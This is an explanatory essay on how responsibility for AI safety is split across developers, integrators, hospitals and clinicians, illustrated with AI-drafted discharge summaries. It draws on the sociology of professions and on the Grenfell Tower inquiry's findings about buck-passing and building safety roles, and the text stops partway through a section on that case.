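# Which Occupations Become Responsible for AI Safety When AI Systems Are Deployed

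## What does responsibility for AI safety mean in a deployment supply chain?

Responsibility for AI safety means preventing the harm that an AI system can do and answering for the harm that happens anyway. Most organisations that use AI have not trained a model themselves, although public argument about responsibility centres on the companies that train large ones. A hospital, bank or council buys a product from a software company, which pays a third company to use its model. Researchers call this an AI supply chain. Decisions at every stage affect whether the product is safe, and the people who make them include contract managers and database specialists as well as machine learning engineers.

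The developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model. An integrator is one that builds a model into a product or connects it to a customer's systems, and the deployer is the one that uses the result in its own work. A person at the end of the chain acts on what the system produces.

Suppose a hospital wants help writing discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next. A software firm sells a tool that drafts them by sending each patient's notes to a developer's language model. An integrator connects the tool to the hospital's electronic records, though strictly speaking the software firm is an integrator too, since it built the model into a product. The hospital's procurement staff bought the tool, its IT department runs it, and a ward doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft. The tool works well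 for some months, until the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The new drafts are shorter and read better, but some of them leave out the patient's allergies. A woman goes home after a chest infection with a letter that doesn't mention her dangerous reaction to penicillin, and the next doctor to treat her has only that letter.

The story is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool of this kind at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. Epic, which supplies the hospital's records system, made the tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud. Epic chose and maintained the model, and the hospital's researchers could not configure or replace it. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor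 had written. Total scores were level, but the AI summaries were less complete, and 20 of them scored two or less out of five for completeness. Of those 20, five lacked medication details and four lacked medical history.

Such tools can also do better than doctors. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test on 1,294 hospital stays in which doctors approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinician-written summaries. The hospital in the example therefore had good reason to buy the tool, but also to be less vigilant, which is part of the difficulty.

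### Where the hazards enter

The software firm creates the first hazard when it configures the system. It writes the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every patient's notes, and so decides how long a summary should be and what counts as relevant. Epic's prompt in Groningen told the model to leave out "routine or non-critical details", a sensible instruction that could still lead it to omit an old penicillin reaction.

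The integrator does the data mapping, which means deciding which fields in the hospital's records feed the tool. Hospitals often keep the same fact in several places, so an allergy may be in a dedicated field, an admission note or a drug chart. In Groningen, laboratory results and imaging findings reached the model only when a clinician had mentioned them in a note. If an integrator handles allergies the same way, the tool receives an allergy only when someone has typed it in a note. A doctor reading a draft that mentions no allergy cannot tell whether the patient has none or the tool never received the information.

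The IT department and the integrator also decide what the tool's account may open. Limits that are too tight make the tool miss part of the record, while limits that are too loose can let it reach confidential material it doesn't need or mix up two patients. The Groningen system ran each summary in its own process, which could access only one patient's data.

When a customer rents a model as a service, the developer can update it at any time because the customer does not hold a copy. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 prompts on several of Anthropic's Claude models. One database function that had passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 failed a test for safe encoding the next day, with no announced change. This is weak evidence on its own, since the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They also cite firmer evidence from Anthropic's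 account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 while the interface that customers' software connects to stayed the same. A newer model can also get worse at one task while improving on average, which an overall score will hide.

Customers have limited means of checking which AI model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Five documented a fixed version name that a customer can keep using. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one the company's safety tests describe. The study relied on public documents and ordinary access, so a large customer with a private contract may learn more.

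The doctor is responsible for the last hazard, which is relying too much on the AI's draft. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Reviewers rated none of the remaining errors as seriously consequential, and the trial covered only one department. Still, the pattern is relevant to the allergy case, because a doctor reading a draft can see and question an invented statement but cannot see a missing one. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records reported missing or confusing information more often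 than invented information.

Seen from each position, the discharge tool looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it decides | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | When to change or retire the model | That a hospital depends on it for allergy warnings |
| Software firm | The prompt and the choice of model | How this hospital records allergies |
| Integrator | Which record fields reach the tool | How the drafts turn out once the connection work ends |
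| Procurement staff | The contract, including any notice of updates | How the tool behaves |
| IT department | Accounts, access and availability | Whether a draft is clinically right |
| Doctor | The final text | What never reached the model, or that the model has changed |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of a supply chain may not know about risks that others built in. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. The missing allergy is an example of the third. The prompt and the data mapping had both worked for months, and the new model may have passed every test its developer ran, but the fault lies in their combination, which only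 the hospital has.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Who, then, was responsible for the missing allergy? The word has at least four meanings in this setting, and each points to somebody else.

Safety work consists of finding hazards, testing, configuring, monitoring and investigating failures. Suppose an IT analyst who samples a few drafts each week notices two letters that omit allergies and files a fault report. She has done safety work, but she can't take the matter further.

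Authority to stop is the power to refuse, change or switch off the system. The hospital's chief information officer can turn the tool off, but will probably want more evidence than two letters, since every ward now depends on it. Only the software firm can bring back the older model, and only if the developer still offers it.

Legal duty is an obligation that a law or regulator places on a named organisation or person before any harm occurs. In the example, the hospital has a legal duty to give its patients safe care, and in practice that duty falls on a chief executive who has never seen the analyst's report. The European Union's AI Act adds separate duties for the "providers" and "deployers" of some systems. The tool itself may be subject to little regulation. Mehri and colleagues report that the Groningen tool did not qualify as a medical device under European rules. In *AI scribes are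 getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 27 AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes, in use in England. None was regulated as a medical device.

Blame follows harm and can take the form of a sanction, a lawsuit, a dismissal or public criticism. In the example, it will most likely fall on the ward doctor, who signed the letter and is the person closest to the injury. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, and it includes both legal duty and blame. Here the chief executive and the doctor are accountable, while the analyst had the relevant knowledge and the chief information officer could switch the system off.

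People can therefore agree on who is responsible and mean different things by the word. Imperial College London states in a heading of its account that "clinicians remain responsible". This clearly gives clinicians the work of checking and probably the blame, but no power over the model. The same division is documented in Groningen, where clinicians must review and edit every draft in live use, while Epic controls the model and keeps the exact prompt secret.

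One response is to require that the different meanings of responsibility align. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies to AI agents a principle from philosophy, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the outcome. If their responsibility exceeds their control, the organisation can move it to the role that already has the controls, so that nobody is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. Applied strictly, though, this principle would let the hospital pass much of its duty to a developer the patient has never heard of. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a compromise in which the organisation using the system stays primarily responsible, and regulators also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge and control. That rule seems better for patients, who need one organisation they can reach,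 but it works only if somebody can establish what each supplier contributed.

### Many hands, and how far each can see

Political theorists and ethicists call this old difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people have contributed to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that teams write software and build on components other people wrote. The problem also arises inside a single organisation, where, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), sharing responsibility among several roles or levels of management can dilute it until no identifiable person is answerable.

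Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI services have changed the problem. Separate organisations now each control their own component and offer it to the others as a service, and data flows connect them. In the older picture, one organisation employs the many hands, or one vendor assembles the components into a finished product that someone there could, at least in principle, open up and inspect. In the hospital's case, the patient's notes pass from its records through the software firm's system to the developer's model, and return as a draft. Each company runs its own part throughout, and can change it after the hospital starts using the system.

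Cobbe and colleagues' central idea is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along the chain. An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but it may have no way to find out who is involved beyond that. The hospital knows its software firm and may know the developer's name, while the developer knows the software firm as one customer among thousands. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that this makes risk assessment, on which much AI regulation depends, difficult, because it requires knowing both how a system was made and where it is used, and in many cases nobody knows both.

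Developers also have more power than their customers. A developer depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may have built its whole product on the developer's model. Large providers offer non-negotiable standard contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and disclaim liability for what happens when people use it.

Cobbe and colleagues' paper is conceptual and does not measure how often hidden links in the supply chain cause harm. A fairly simple check could catch the allergy fault even if the hospital cannot see those links. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down what a model must always do, test for it in separate risk categories, and block any update that fails. A hospital could keep records for fifty fictional patients with known allergies and require the drafts to include all fifty warnings. This would catch the fault but not explain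 it, and it would prevent harm only if the hospital could refuse the update or switch the tool off.

A reviewer of the Cobbe paper for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, accepts that it may be impossible to tell which organisation, or which combination of them, caused a given output, but objects that courts have faced such cases before. Under joint and several liability, for instance, an injured person can recover the full sum from any one of several wrongdoers, who then argue about shares among themselves. This settles who pays, but not who should have been sampling letters on that Tuesday.

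### Why developers look elsewhere

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They asked what harms the interviewees' systems might cause and whose job it was to deal with them. The interviewees readily acknowledged harms but repeatedly said the duty to act belonged to somebody else, usually outside their own team.

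Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing a large program into self-contained parts that engineers can use without knowing what is inside them. Engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and big systems would be very hard to build otherwise. But engineers who are used to ignoring the inside of other people's code can easily come to ignore what other people do with theirs. A researcher near the top of the chain compared his work to making the machinery that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. He could not see how to prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer in the middle, who assembled translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he used and assumed that the next engineer would know about bias. He said "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the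 service. Further down, a technical lead at a virtual reality company was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

Widder and Nafus heard these remarks as statements of fact about how the work is organised rather than as excuses, and the remarks were largely accurate. One speaker said that nobody had given him time for responsible AI, so he did none. In the discharge example, the same people would each behave reasonably. The developer's engineer would leave allergies to the software firm, the firm would leave them to the hospital, and the hospital's contract would leave them to the doctor.

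The sample is small, and what people say about their work in interviews may differ from what they do. The interviews also predate the spread of rented language models through ordinary business software. But *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's literature review, also lists modularity, together with the supply chain metaphor, among four common barriers. The interviews contain exceptions too. One company cancelled a contract after press reports about what its customer was doing. A team that disliked a client's plan to track garment workers by video neglected the project until the client left. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition.

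Widder and Nafus offer three ways forward. Companies could accept modularity and divide the duties more clearly, for example with a document that travels with the model and that each organisation adds to. They could strengthen the connections between organisations, through contracts and through customers who ask their suppliers harder questions. Or they could abandon modular development for some purposes and build each system together with the people it will affect, which is slower and gives up scale. For a hospital buying a discharge tool, the second is the most practical, since a contract can require notice of a model change, and the software firm and the ward can work out together where allergies are recorded. Somebody has to do that work, though, and the interviews suggest that companies do not value it highly. Filling in ethics assessments and documents that describe a model's limits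 was low-status work that teams commonly handed to contractors.

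## How do occupations gain, share or avoid a new kind of work?

When doctors wrote the discharge letters themselves, nobody in the hospital had to check samples of AI drafts or question a model update, and no occupation there has an obvious claim to these tasks now. New work that belonged to no occupation has appeared many times before, and sociologists have a fairly developed account of who ends up with it.

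Most of that account comes from *The System of Professions* (1988) by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Abbott thought earlier scholars had paid too much attention to how professions organise themselves, through associations, licences and codes of ethics, and too little to the work they do. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work. One occupation's claim usually excludes others, so when an occupation gains or gives up work, neighbouring occupations are affected. Abbott therefore treats the professions as a single system.

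### How an occupation claims a problem

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025), a study of surgical care for older people, quotes his summary that an occupation claims work by being able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". A doctor diagnoses by sorting a patient's complaints into a category that medicine recognises, and treats by doing what that category calls for. Inference is the reasoning the doctor uses to choose a treatment when the diagnosis doesn't settle it.

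The amount of inference a kind of work requires also affects how easy it is to attack a profession's claim to that work. If every diagnosis leads automatically to one treatment, a clerk with a manual can do the job. If every case has to be reasoned from scratch, outsiders start to doubt that the profession has any expertise. Abbott thinks both extremes weaken a profession. Library cataloguing became too routine when librarians wrote down the rules of a once esoteric skill, and the work passed to lower-ranking clerical staff.

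In the discharge example, the analyst who recognises that two faulty letters show the same fault has made a diagnosis. Tracing the cause is inference, and the hospital employs nobody to do that. The software firm decides on the treatment, which is a return to the older model. The parts of the task that Abbott's professions keep together are therefore split between organisations, and any occupation that wants to claim AI faults as its own work has to bring them back together.

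Abstract knowledge allows an occupation to claim a problem it has never handled before. Many occupations, including beauticians, have licences, and estate agents have a code of ethics, but in a passage that Carrigan quotes in *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*, Abbott writes that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Medicine could take over alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity because doctors had general ideas about disease that they could extend to them. American railway dispatchers were experts in moving trains efficiently through a network, which is close to the central problem of what became operations research. But they had no such general ideas, so their knowledge was never applied outside the railway, and their occupation declined with the railway.

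Several occupations could extend their existing concepts to cover the missing allergy. A patient safety officer could call it a medication error, a security manager an uncontrolled change by a supplier, and a statistician a shift in the distribution of outputs. Each description is reasonable, but each implies a different remedy and a different person to put in charge.

### Where the claims are heard, and what opens them up

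Occupations claim control over work in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. As *Working Under the Gun* (2021) puts it, doctors have exclusive control over "sticking knives into people", and statute, public opinion and hospital procedure all uphold it. Most claims are less secure, because the law, public opinion and workplace practice often support different claims.

While writing the book, Abbott had already found that formal agreements between occupations can be a poor guide to who does the work. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he studied lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The American Bar Association negotiated treaty-like agreements with collection agencies in 1937, insurance adjusters in 1939, estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944. Abbott mostly left these out of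 his analysis, reporting that practitioners ignored the agreements at state level and that the national ones had little to do with what happened in offices. Legal permission can be just as poor a guide today. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (2011) notes that many more countries now let nurses prescribe, but that what "nurse prescribing" means in practice varies greatly, even within one country.

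Boundaries between occupations are even less clear inside the workplace. Abbott uses the term "workplace assimilation" for how people without formal training learn a craft version of a profession's knowledge by working beside those who have the training. An analyst who reads discharge letters every week for a year will learn to spot a dangerous omission, whatever her job title.

Abbott traces new work to changes in technology and organisations, which can weaken an existing jurisdiction or create a task that belongs to nobody, as the spread of computers did. An occupation that takes on this work may neglect its older work, which another occupation can then claim. Work can change hands without a fight. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' body in England, complained that City of London merchants, tired of delay and expense, had practically stopped taking commercial disputes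 to the High Court and were using arbitrators of their own choosing. Abbott found little evidence that the lawyers fought back seriously. Responsibility for a hospital's AI tool could move from the IT department to the supplier in the same way, through a support contract that nobody in the hospital thinks of as a decision about safety.

### Six settlements

A contest ends, at least for a while, in a settlement, which is a stable arrangement between occupations over who controls the work. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists six kinds of settlement from Abbott's book.

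Under full control one occupation does the work and keeps others out, as surgeons do.

In subordination, an occupation keeps its claim to the work and hands the tasks to people of lower rank. English solicitors had a monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring land, but by the twentieth century they had handed the work to managing clerks, whom they supervised very loosely. By one estimate there were about 75,000 clerks in 1939, or five for every solicitor. A profession has to watch its subordinates, because they may side with a competitor or take on more of the work themselves. When the state began to take over legal work in the late nineteenth century, some of the clerks went over to it. In American hospitals between the 1940s and the 1960s, pathologists had to push back against laboratory workers who had begun to interpret the tests they ran.

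In a division of labour, occupations of roughly equal standing each take part of the work. Lawyers and accountants divided income tax work this way after a long history of court cases. A hospital might similarly make IT staff responsible for its AI tool's access and availability, and clinicians responsible for its content. It would then be unclear which group was responsible for the missing allergy.

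Under intellectual control, an occupation keeps control of the theory and lets others practise. Mid-twentieth-century American psychiatry came close to this, since psychiatrists claimed authority over the ideas behind psychotherapy while psychologists and social workers did much of the treating. Abbott regards the arrangement as unstable. People who apply a theory every day will eventually feel able to teach it. A central AI governance team that writes testing standards for hospital wards it never visits would be in the psychiatrists' position.

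Advisory control is weaker because an adviser, even when right, may have no way to make anybody act. The clergy once had the leading claim to deal with people's private troubles, lost it to psychiatry and psychotherapy, and kept a role as advisers alongside medicine.

Occupations can also share work by dividing the clients. In England, physicians once treated the upper classes, surgeons the middle classes and apothecaries the poor. A similar division could arise with AI if large hospitals hire their own testers and small practices rely on whatever the supplier tells them.

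Sako and colleagues studied online job advertisements for legal work in Britain and the United States from 2014 to 2020 to see which jobs asked for digital skills. They expected that where lawyers guard the boundaries of their work tightly, digital tasks would go to lawyers or their paralegals, and that where the boundaries are looser, firms would bring in data scientists and other non-lawyers as colleagues. They compared traditional British law firms with newer firms that non-lawyers may own, the United States with Britain, and the legal sector with other sectors. The evidence supported these expectations. Digital skills also earned a smaller pay premium where lawyers' control was tighter, which suggests that a profession may take in new work without valuing it much.

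Job advertisements show what employers want, but the people hired may do different work. The study is also about drafting and reviewing documents by computer, which can be profitable. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that new technical work will automatically go to technical workers. Medicine is among the best-protected occupations, so by this logic hospitals would tend to keep AI checking among doctors and the people who work under them.

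A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, recommends it warmly to librarians but notes that its theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them. According to the review, readers can work out where occupations will clash, "but we will not know the outcomes in advance".

### Work that people would rather not have

A larger difficulty in applying Abbott to safety is that much safety work offers neither income nor standing. He describes professions as "carnivorous competitors" that grow by taking over one another's jurisdictions, which makes sense for tax advice or surgery, where the winner gains both. Someone who checks fifty discharge letters a week gets little credit when nothing goes wrong, and is held responsible for missing the problem when something does.

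The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term "dirty work" for work that is physically, socially or morally unpleasant. In the 1950s he observed that occupations protect their status by "hiving off" such tasks to others. The contractors who filled in ethics assessments for Widder and Nafus's interviewees were doing work that engineers had hived off. Abbott also mentions that the leading American law firms could shed cases they found inconvenient or socially awkward, such as negligence claims against railways. His theory therefore allows for occupations avoiding work, but he writes mainly about those taking on more of it.

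Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, found that safety specialists with master's degrees could lose their authority by hiving off menial work to others. She studied two groups of specialists at "Eastern", her pseudonym for a large American research university with more than 500 laboratories. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The groups had similar legal mandates and qualifications, and the head of each chaired the committee that approved laboratories to work with its materials. Researchers in 71 laboratories dealt with both groups. Huising shadowed the groups five days a week for four months, kept returning for another 22 months, and carried out 61 interviews.

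The groups differed in who did the chores. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, trained people and inspected once a year. They left waste, supplies and spills to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. The health physicists did all of this work themselves. They delivered containers, took away the waste and wiped floors and sinks at least every two weeks to test for contamination. Their most senior member once climbed into a vent room to change filthy filters, because an outside contractor would have taken several days to come.

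For decades this made no visible difference. Then, after a government inspection in 1999, the university set up a management system that was meant to move safety oversight from the specialists to the academent departments and that let managers hear complaints. Researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists, who dealt with all of them inside the laboratory. They raised thirteen about the biosafety officers, and eleven of those reached managers. The managers made the officers write their judgement down as standard procedures, which let the departments take over much of the oversight. Researchers hated both groups' rule that laboratory doors stay closed, but managers heard only about the officers' version. When it emerged that no regulation required it, the university changed the policy. Managers also moved the disposal of needles and broken glass from the officers to the health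 physicists, who asked for and got extra staff and money in return.

Huising argues that doing chores got the health physicists into the laboratories. They learned which laboratories were careless and which were under pressure to publish, and they did favours that people remembered. She calls the result relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. The chores also provided information. One junior biosafety officer discovered several unregistered laboratories after noticing that waste contractors sometimes found containers outside laboratories that had never produced such waste before. A senior colleague couldn't see the need for this, since laboratories were supposed to register. Finding out which AI tools a hospital's staff really use can be similarly difficult.

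The study covers one university and two small groups. The biosafety officers also covered more than 200 laboratories, against the physicists' 100 or so, which left less time for each. Huising argues that workload doesn't explain the result, because she compared only the shared laboratories and because the same occupations divide the chores differently at other universities. A more serious limitation is that she measured authority, using complaints and lost tasks, and didn't count accidents. Greater authority may not lead to greater safety. One health physicist said the advantage of fixing a problem on the spot is that "there is no record" and nobody outside the laboratory hears of it. That helps trust between people who meet every fortnight, but it would be a poor way to handle a fault in a discharge tool that forty other hospitals have also bought.

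Huising's specialists had a clear mandate, but new work can also fall between two professions. Katherine Kellogg's *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts* (2014) studied American community health centres where a reform required doctors and lawyers to cooperate on behalf of poor patients. Neither profession much wanted to learn the other's ways. Community health workers, who rank well below both, made the cooperation possible. They passed on the information each side needed, put requests into terms the other side already used, and did the tedious tasks that neither wanted, so the doctors and lawyers could go on working much as before.

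In the discharge example, a broker would most obviously work between the ward and the software firm, and a nurse with some training in the records system could probably do the job. Brokers gain their position by accepting chores, as the health physicists did, but brokers have less leverage. The health physicists could threaten a laboratory's licence, whereas Kellogg's health workers depended on the goodwill of two stronger professions. Such an arrangement can work well for years without giving the broker any power to stop anything.

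### Five questions

Abbott's scheme and these studies together suggest what to ask about any occupation that might become responsible for a deployed AI system.

**Who sees the hazard?** Abbott calls this diagnosis. Huising's correction is that seeing a hazard depends as much on being there regularly as on training. The biosafety officers knew more biology than the waste contractors but still didn't know where all the biological material was.

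To treat a problem, an occupation needs power over the thing that has gone wrong, such as the ability to stop an AI system. That power may be technical or contractual, or it may depend on colleagues doing as they are asked, and an occupation can have one kind without the others.

To take on a new kind of work, an occupation needs general ideas that apply to the new problem, and sometimes no single occupation has them. When infusion pumps were connected to hospital networks, for example, clinical engineers understood the pumps while IT staff understood the network.

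A statute can make a named role responsible for a kind of work even if no occupation had won that responsibility for itself, as English building law does with the "principal designer". The fate of the American lawyers' treaties is a reason to check what happens in the workplace after the law names a role.

**Who can insure or price the risk?** Abbott says little about this question, which concerns the cost of being accountable. An occupation will accept accountability more readily if it can estimate that cost and pass it on. English solicitors must carry insurance against their own mistakes and can recover the premium through their fees. A salaried IT analyst charges no fees, so cannot recover the cost this way. Large model providers try to avoid the cost through the disclaimers that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

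When all five answers point to one occupation, Abbott's theory implies that occupation has full control over the work, as surgeons have over surgery. Few AI deployments resemble this case. The theory's more interesting predictions concern cases where the answers point to different occupations.

If the law makes one occupation responsible but another has the relevant knowledge, and both work for the same employer, the second will probably become subordinate to the first. This happens in conveyancing, where the named person signs and somebody junior does the work. The arrangement can be safe if the person signing is able to judge the junior's work. If the knowledge is in another company, subordination is impossible, because a hospital can't give orders to a developer's engineers. The occupations then have to divide the work by contract, and hazards that arise from the combination of their parts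 will tend to be neither's responsibility.

People who see the hazard but can't stop the system become advisers. Huising's study suggests that their influence will depend on what they do for their colleagues between warnings, and that an adviser who appears once a year with a checklist will lose influence to managers. Where two occupations each hold half of the knowledge, someone may become a broker between them, most likely from a lower-ranking group that would benefit from the role.

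The fifth question bears on the others. Whoever prices the risk can set conditions for everyone else without doing any safety work. For example, an insurer or a supplier's lawyers can require a human signature on every draft. This would settle who pays, but it would also give the signing occupation a strong reason to object. Abbott's theory suggests that a well-protected occupation, such as medicine, will object more effectively than a new one.

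Finally, nobody may want the work. Hughes's observation is then the best guide: occupations that can refuse the chores will do so, leaving them to people who are already present and lack the standing to pass them on. The occupations that refuse the chores may well keep the agreeable parts, such as writing the policy or evaluating new models. The workplace arrangement governs who does what from day to day, but after an accident the legal arrangement determines who is responsible. A solicitor who hadn't looked at a clerk's conveyancing for months, for example, still had to answer for it.

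## What happened when building law named new safety roles?

During the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor each assumed that someone else was responsible for fire safety. The new cladding included aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the cladding and then over the whole building, killing 72 people.

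The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) on the fire describes a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" among the construction professionals. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the former judge who led the inquiry, said that nobody would accept responsibility for choosing the cladding panels. Everyone the inquiry asked said that making sure the panels were suitable had been someone else's job.

English law had required someone to coordinate safety on large building projects since 1995, and it created more such roles after the fire. Building is therefore a long-running test of whether naming an occupation in law can put it in charge of a hazard.

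### Overlapping contracts and an unfinished fire strategy

The client was the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the council's housing. It hired an architecture firm, Studio E, and later a main contractor, Rydon. Rydon's design and build contract made it responsible for the design as well as the construction. Rydon took over Studio E's appointment and hired a specialist, Harley, to design and install the cladding. On paper, all three firms had a duty to make sure the cladding met the Building Regulations, the legal standards for building work in England.

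| Firm | Its duty under the contracts | What its staff assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Rydon, main contractor | The whole design and construction, including Studio E's earlier work | The specialists, or the council's inspectors, would find any mistake |
| Studio E, architect | Checking Harley's drawings against the legal requirements | It only had to check that the drawings matched the intended appearance |
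| Harley, cladding subcontractor | The design of the outer wall and its compliance with the regulations | Studio E had already checked the materials |

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Rydon could have prevented much of the confusion with a matrix of responsibilities, a chart of which firm takes which decision, but it never made one. The panel criticised Rydon for having nobody able to judge its specialist subcontractors' work and for thinking it had met its obligations by appointing them. It did not object to subcontracting itself, since no contractor can employ every kind of specialist. The manager in charge of the contract appeared not to realise that Rydon answered to the client for Studio E's mistakes.

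Contracts were also late or missing. Harley worked under a letter of intent that both sides expected to replace with a formal contract, but Rydon never sent one and Harley doesn't seem to have asked. The letter bound Harley to the terms of Rydon's own contract with the TMO, which Harley had not read in full. Studio E signed the deed for its work with Rydon in February 2016, almost two years after that work began, when the refurbishment was nearly over. The freelance designer who drew the cladding for Harley had no formal contract, and the installers agreed their terms by word of mouth.

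People inside Harley made the same assumptions. Its owner believed that the design manager had checked the materials. The design manager said he had not considered the question and thought his job was to keep the drawings on schedule. The freelance designer assumed that others had chosen the materials before he arrived.

Several people noticed parts of the problem. In May 2012 a resident, Edward Daffarn, asked whether Studio E had ever worked on a tower block. It had no experience of cladding one, and the TMO does not appear to have answered him. In November 2014 Claire Williams, the TMO's project manager, emailed Rydon to ask about the cladding's fire resistance after what she called a "Lacknall moment", apparently a reference to Lakanal House, a London tower block where six people died in a fire in 2009. There is no evidence that Rydon replied, and it took no action when she asked again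 the next April. An employee of the company that made the cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire moving through the space behind cladding, emailed Harley to warn of a "weak link for fire" in the window design. None of the three people at Harley who received his email acted on it.

Daffarn and the supplier's employee had no power over the design. Williams represented the client and could have insisted on an answer, and the panel concluded that she should have. Even someone entitled to a reply may not get one if the person asked thinks the subject is another firm's responsibility.

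The fire engineers were the people most likely to understand the danger. The TMO had hired the firm Exova to write a fire safety strategy, the document that explains how a building will resist fire and let people escape. Exova produced three versions, all drafts. In the third, from November 2013, it gave a provisional opinion that the refurbishment would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the tower, and promised to confirm this in a later version. The draft did not mention the new cladding, and Exova never wrote the later version.

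Nobody at the TMO seems to have read the drafts carefully. Rydon's contracts manager reviewed the third draft twice without noticing that it was unfinished, and the minutes of a meeting in April 2014 wrongly recorded the strategy as complete. He agreed at that meeting to contact Exova and repeated the promise at several later ones, but after October the minutes stopped mentioning it. Rydon had decided not to appoint a fire engineer, probably to save money, and apparently told nobody. Studio E went on sending Exova questions. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week five* quotes the contracts manager on this as saying "if you are getting some free advice then great".

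Moore-Bick called the missing final report "probably critical", because an engineer who had studied the proposed cladding should have seen that it did not follow the official guidance. The inquiry panel also blamed Exova for not asking for the information it lacked. But Exova was only an adviser, and no rule required the contractor to consult it before the cladding was installed.

Clearer responsibilities might not have prevented the fire. A matrix of responsibilities would have shown who had to choose the panels, but that person would probably have chosen badly. None of the staff Studio E, Rydon and Harley assigned to the job understood the relevant parts of the Building Regulations. Harley's project manager was 25, had a foundation degree in motor sport engineering and had never managed a project before. Some manufacturers had also deliberately misled buyers about how their products behaved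 in a fire.

The council's building control department, which checks plans and work against the regulations, was supposed to be the last safeguard. Rydon's contracts manager regarded it as a "resource" that Rydon was paying for, and the department saw its job as helping contractors finish. It could reject the plans, but Studio E sent it old drawings and nobody told it that the panels had a polyethylene core.

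### From planning supervisor to principal designer

The project also had a safety coordinator. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, known as CDM, protect people from the risks of construction work. The government issued the first version in 1994, with the coordinator's job titled planning supervisor. It replaced the regulations in 2007, changing the title to CDM coordinator, and again in 2015, changing it to principal designer.

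Planning supervisors and CDM coordinators did not have to belong to the design team. Clients often hired safety consultants for these roles, who could comment on the drawings but not change them. A consultant might point out that a roof would be dangerous to maintain, but the architect still decided whether to redraw it.

The 2015 regulations were meant to move the job to the people with power over the design. They abolished the coordinator role and required the client to appoint a principal designer on any project with more than one contractor. According to *Industry guidance for principal designers* (2015), from the construction industry's training board (CITB), the principal designer "must be a designer and have control over the pre-construction ...". The role can be held by an organisation or an individual. The professional bodies for architects, engineers and surveyors supported the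 change, and they describe preparing their members for it in *CDM 2015 an inter institutional report*, published by the Construction Industry Council (CIC).

The reform was well reasoned. Abbott's theory would also support it, because the reform gave coordination to an established profession that already had the client's attention and controlled the drawings. But the reform depended on architects wanting the work.

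### Insurance and the refusals at Grenfell

The new rules took effect in April 2015, during the Grenfell refurbishment, and clients with projects under way had until early October to appoint a principal designer. The TMO's coordinator was Artelia, a consultancy that also managed the contract and the costs. Artelia UK's *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry* describes the company's roles on the project as "administrative in nature".

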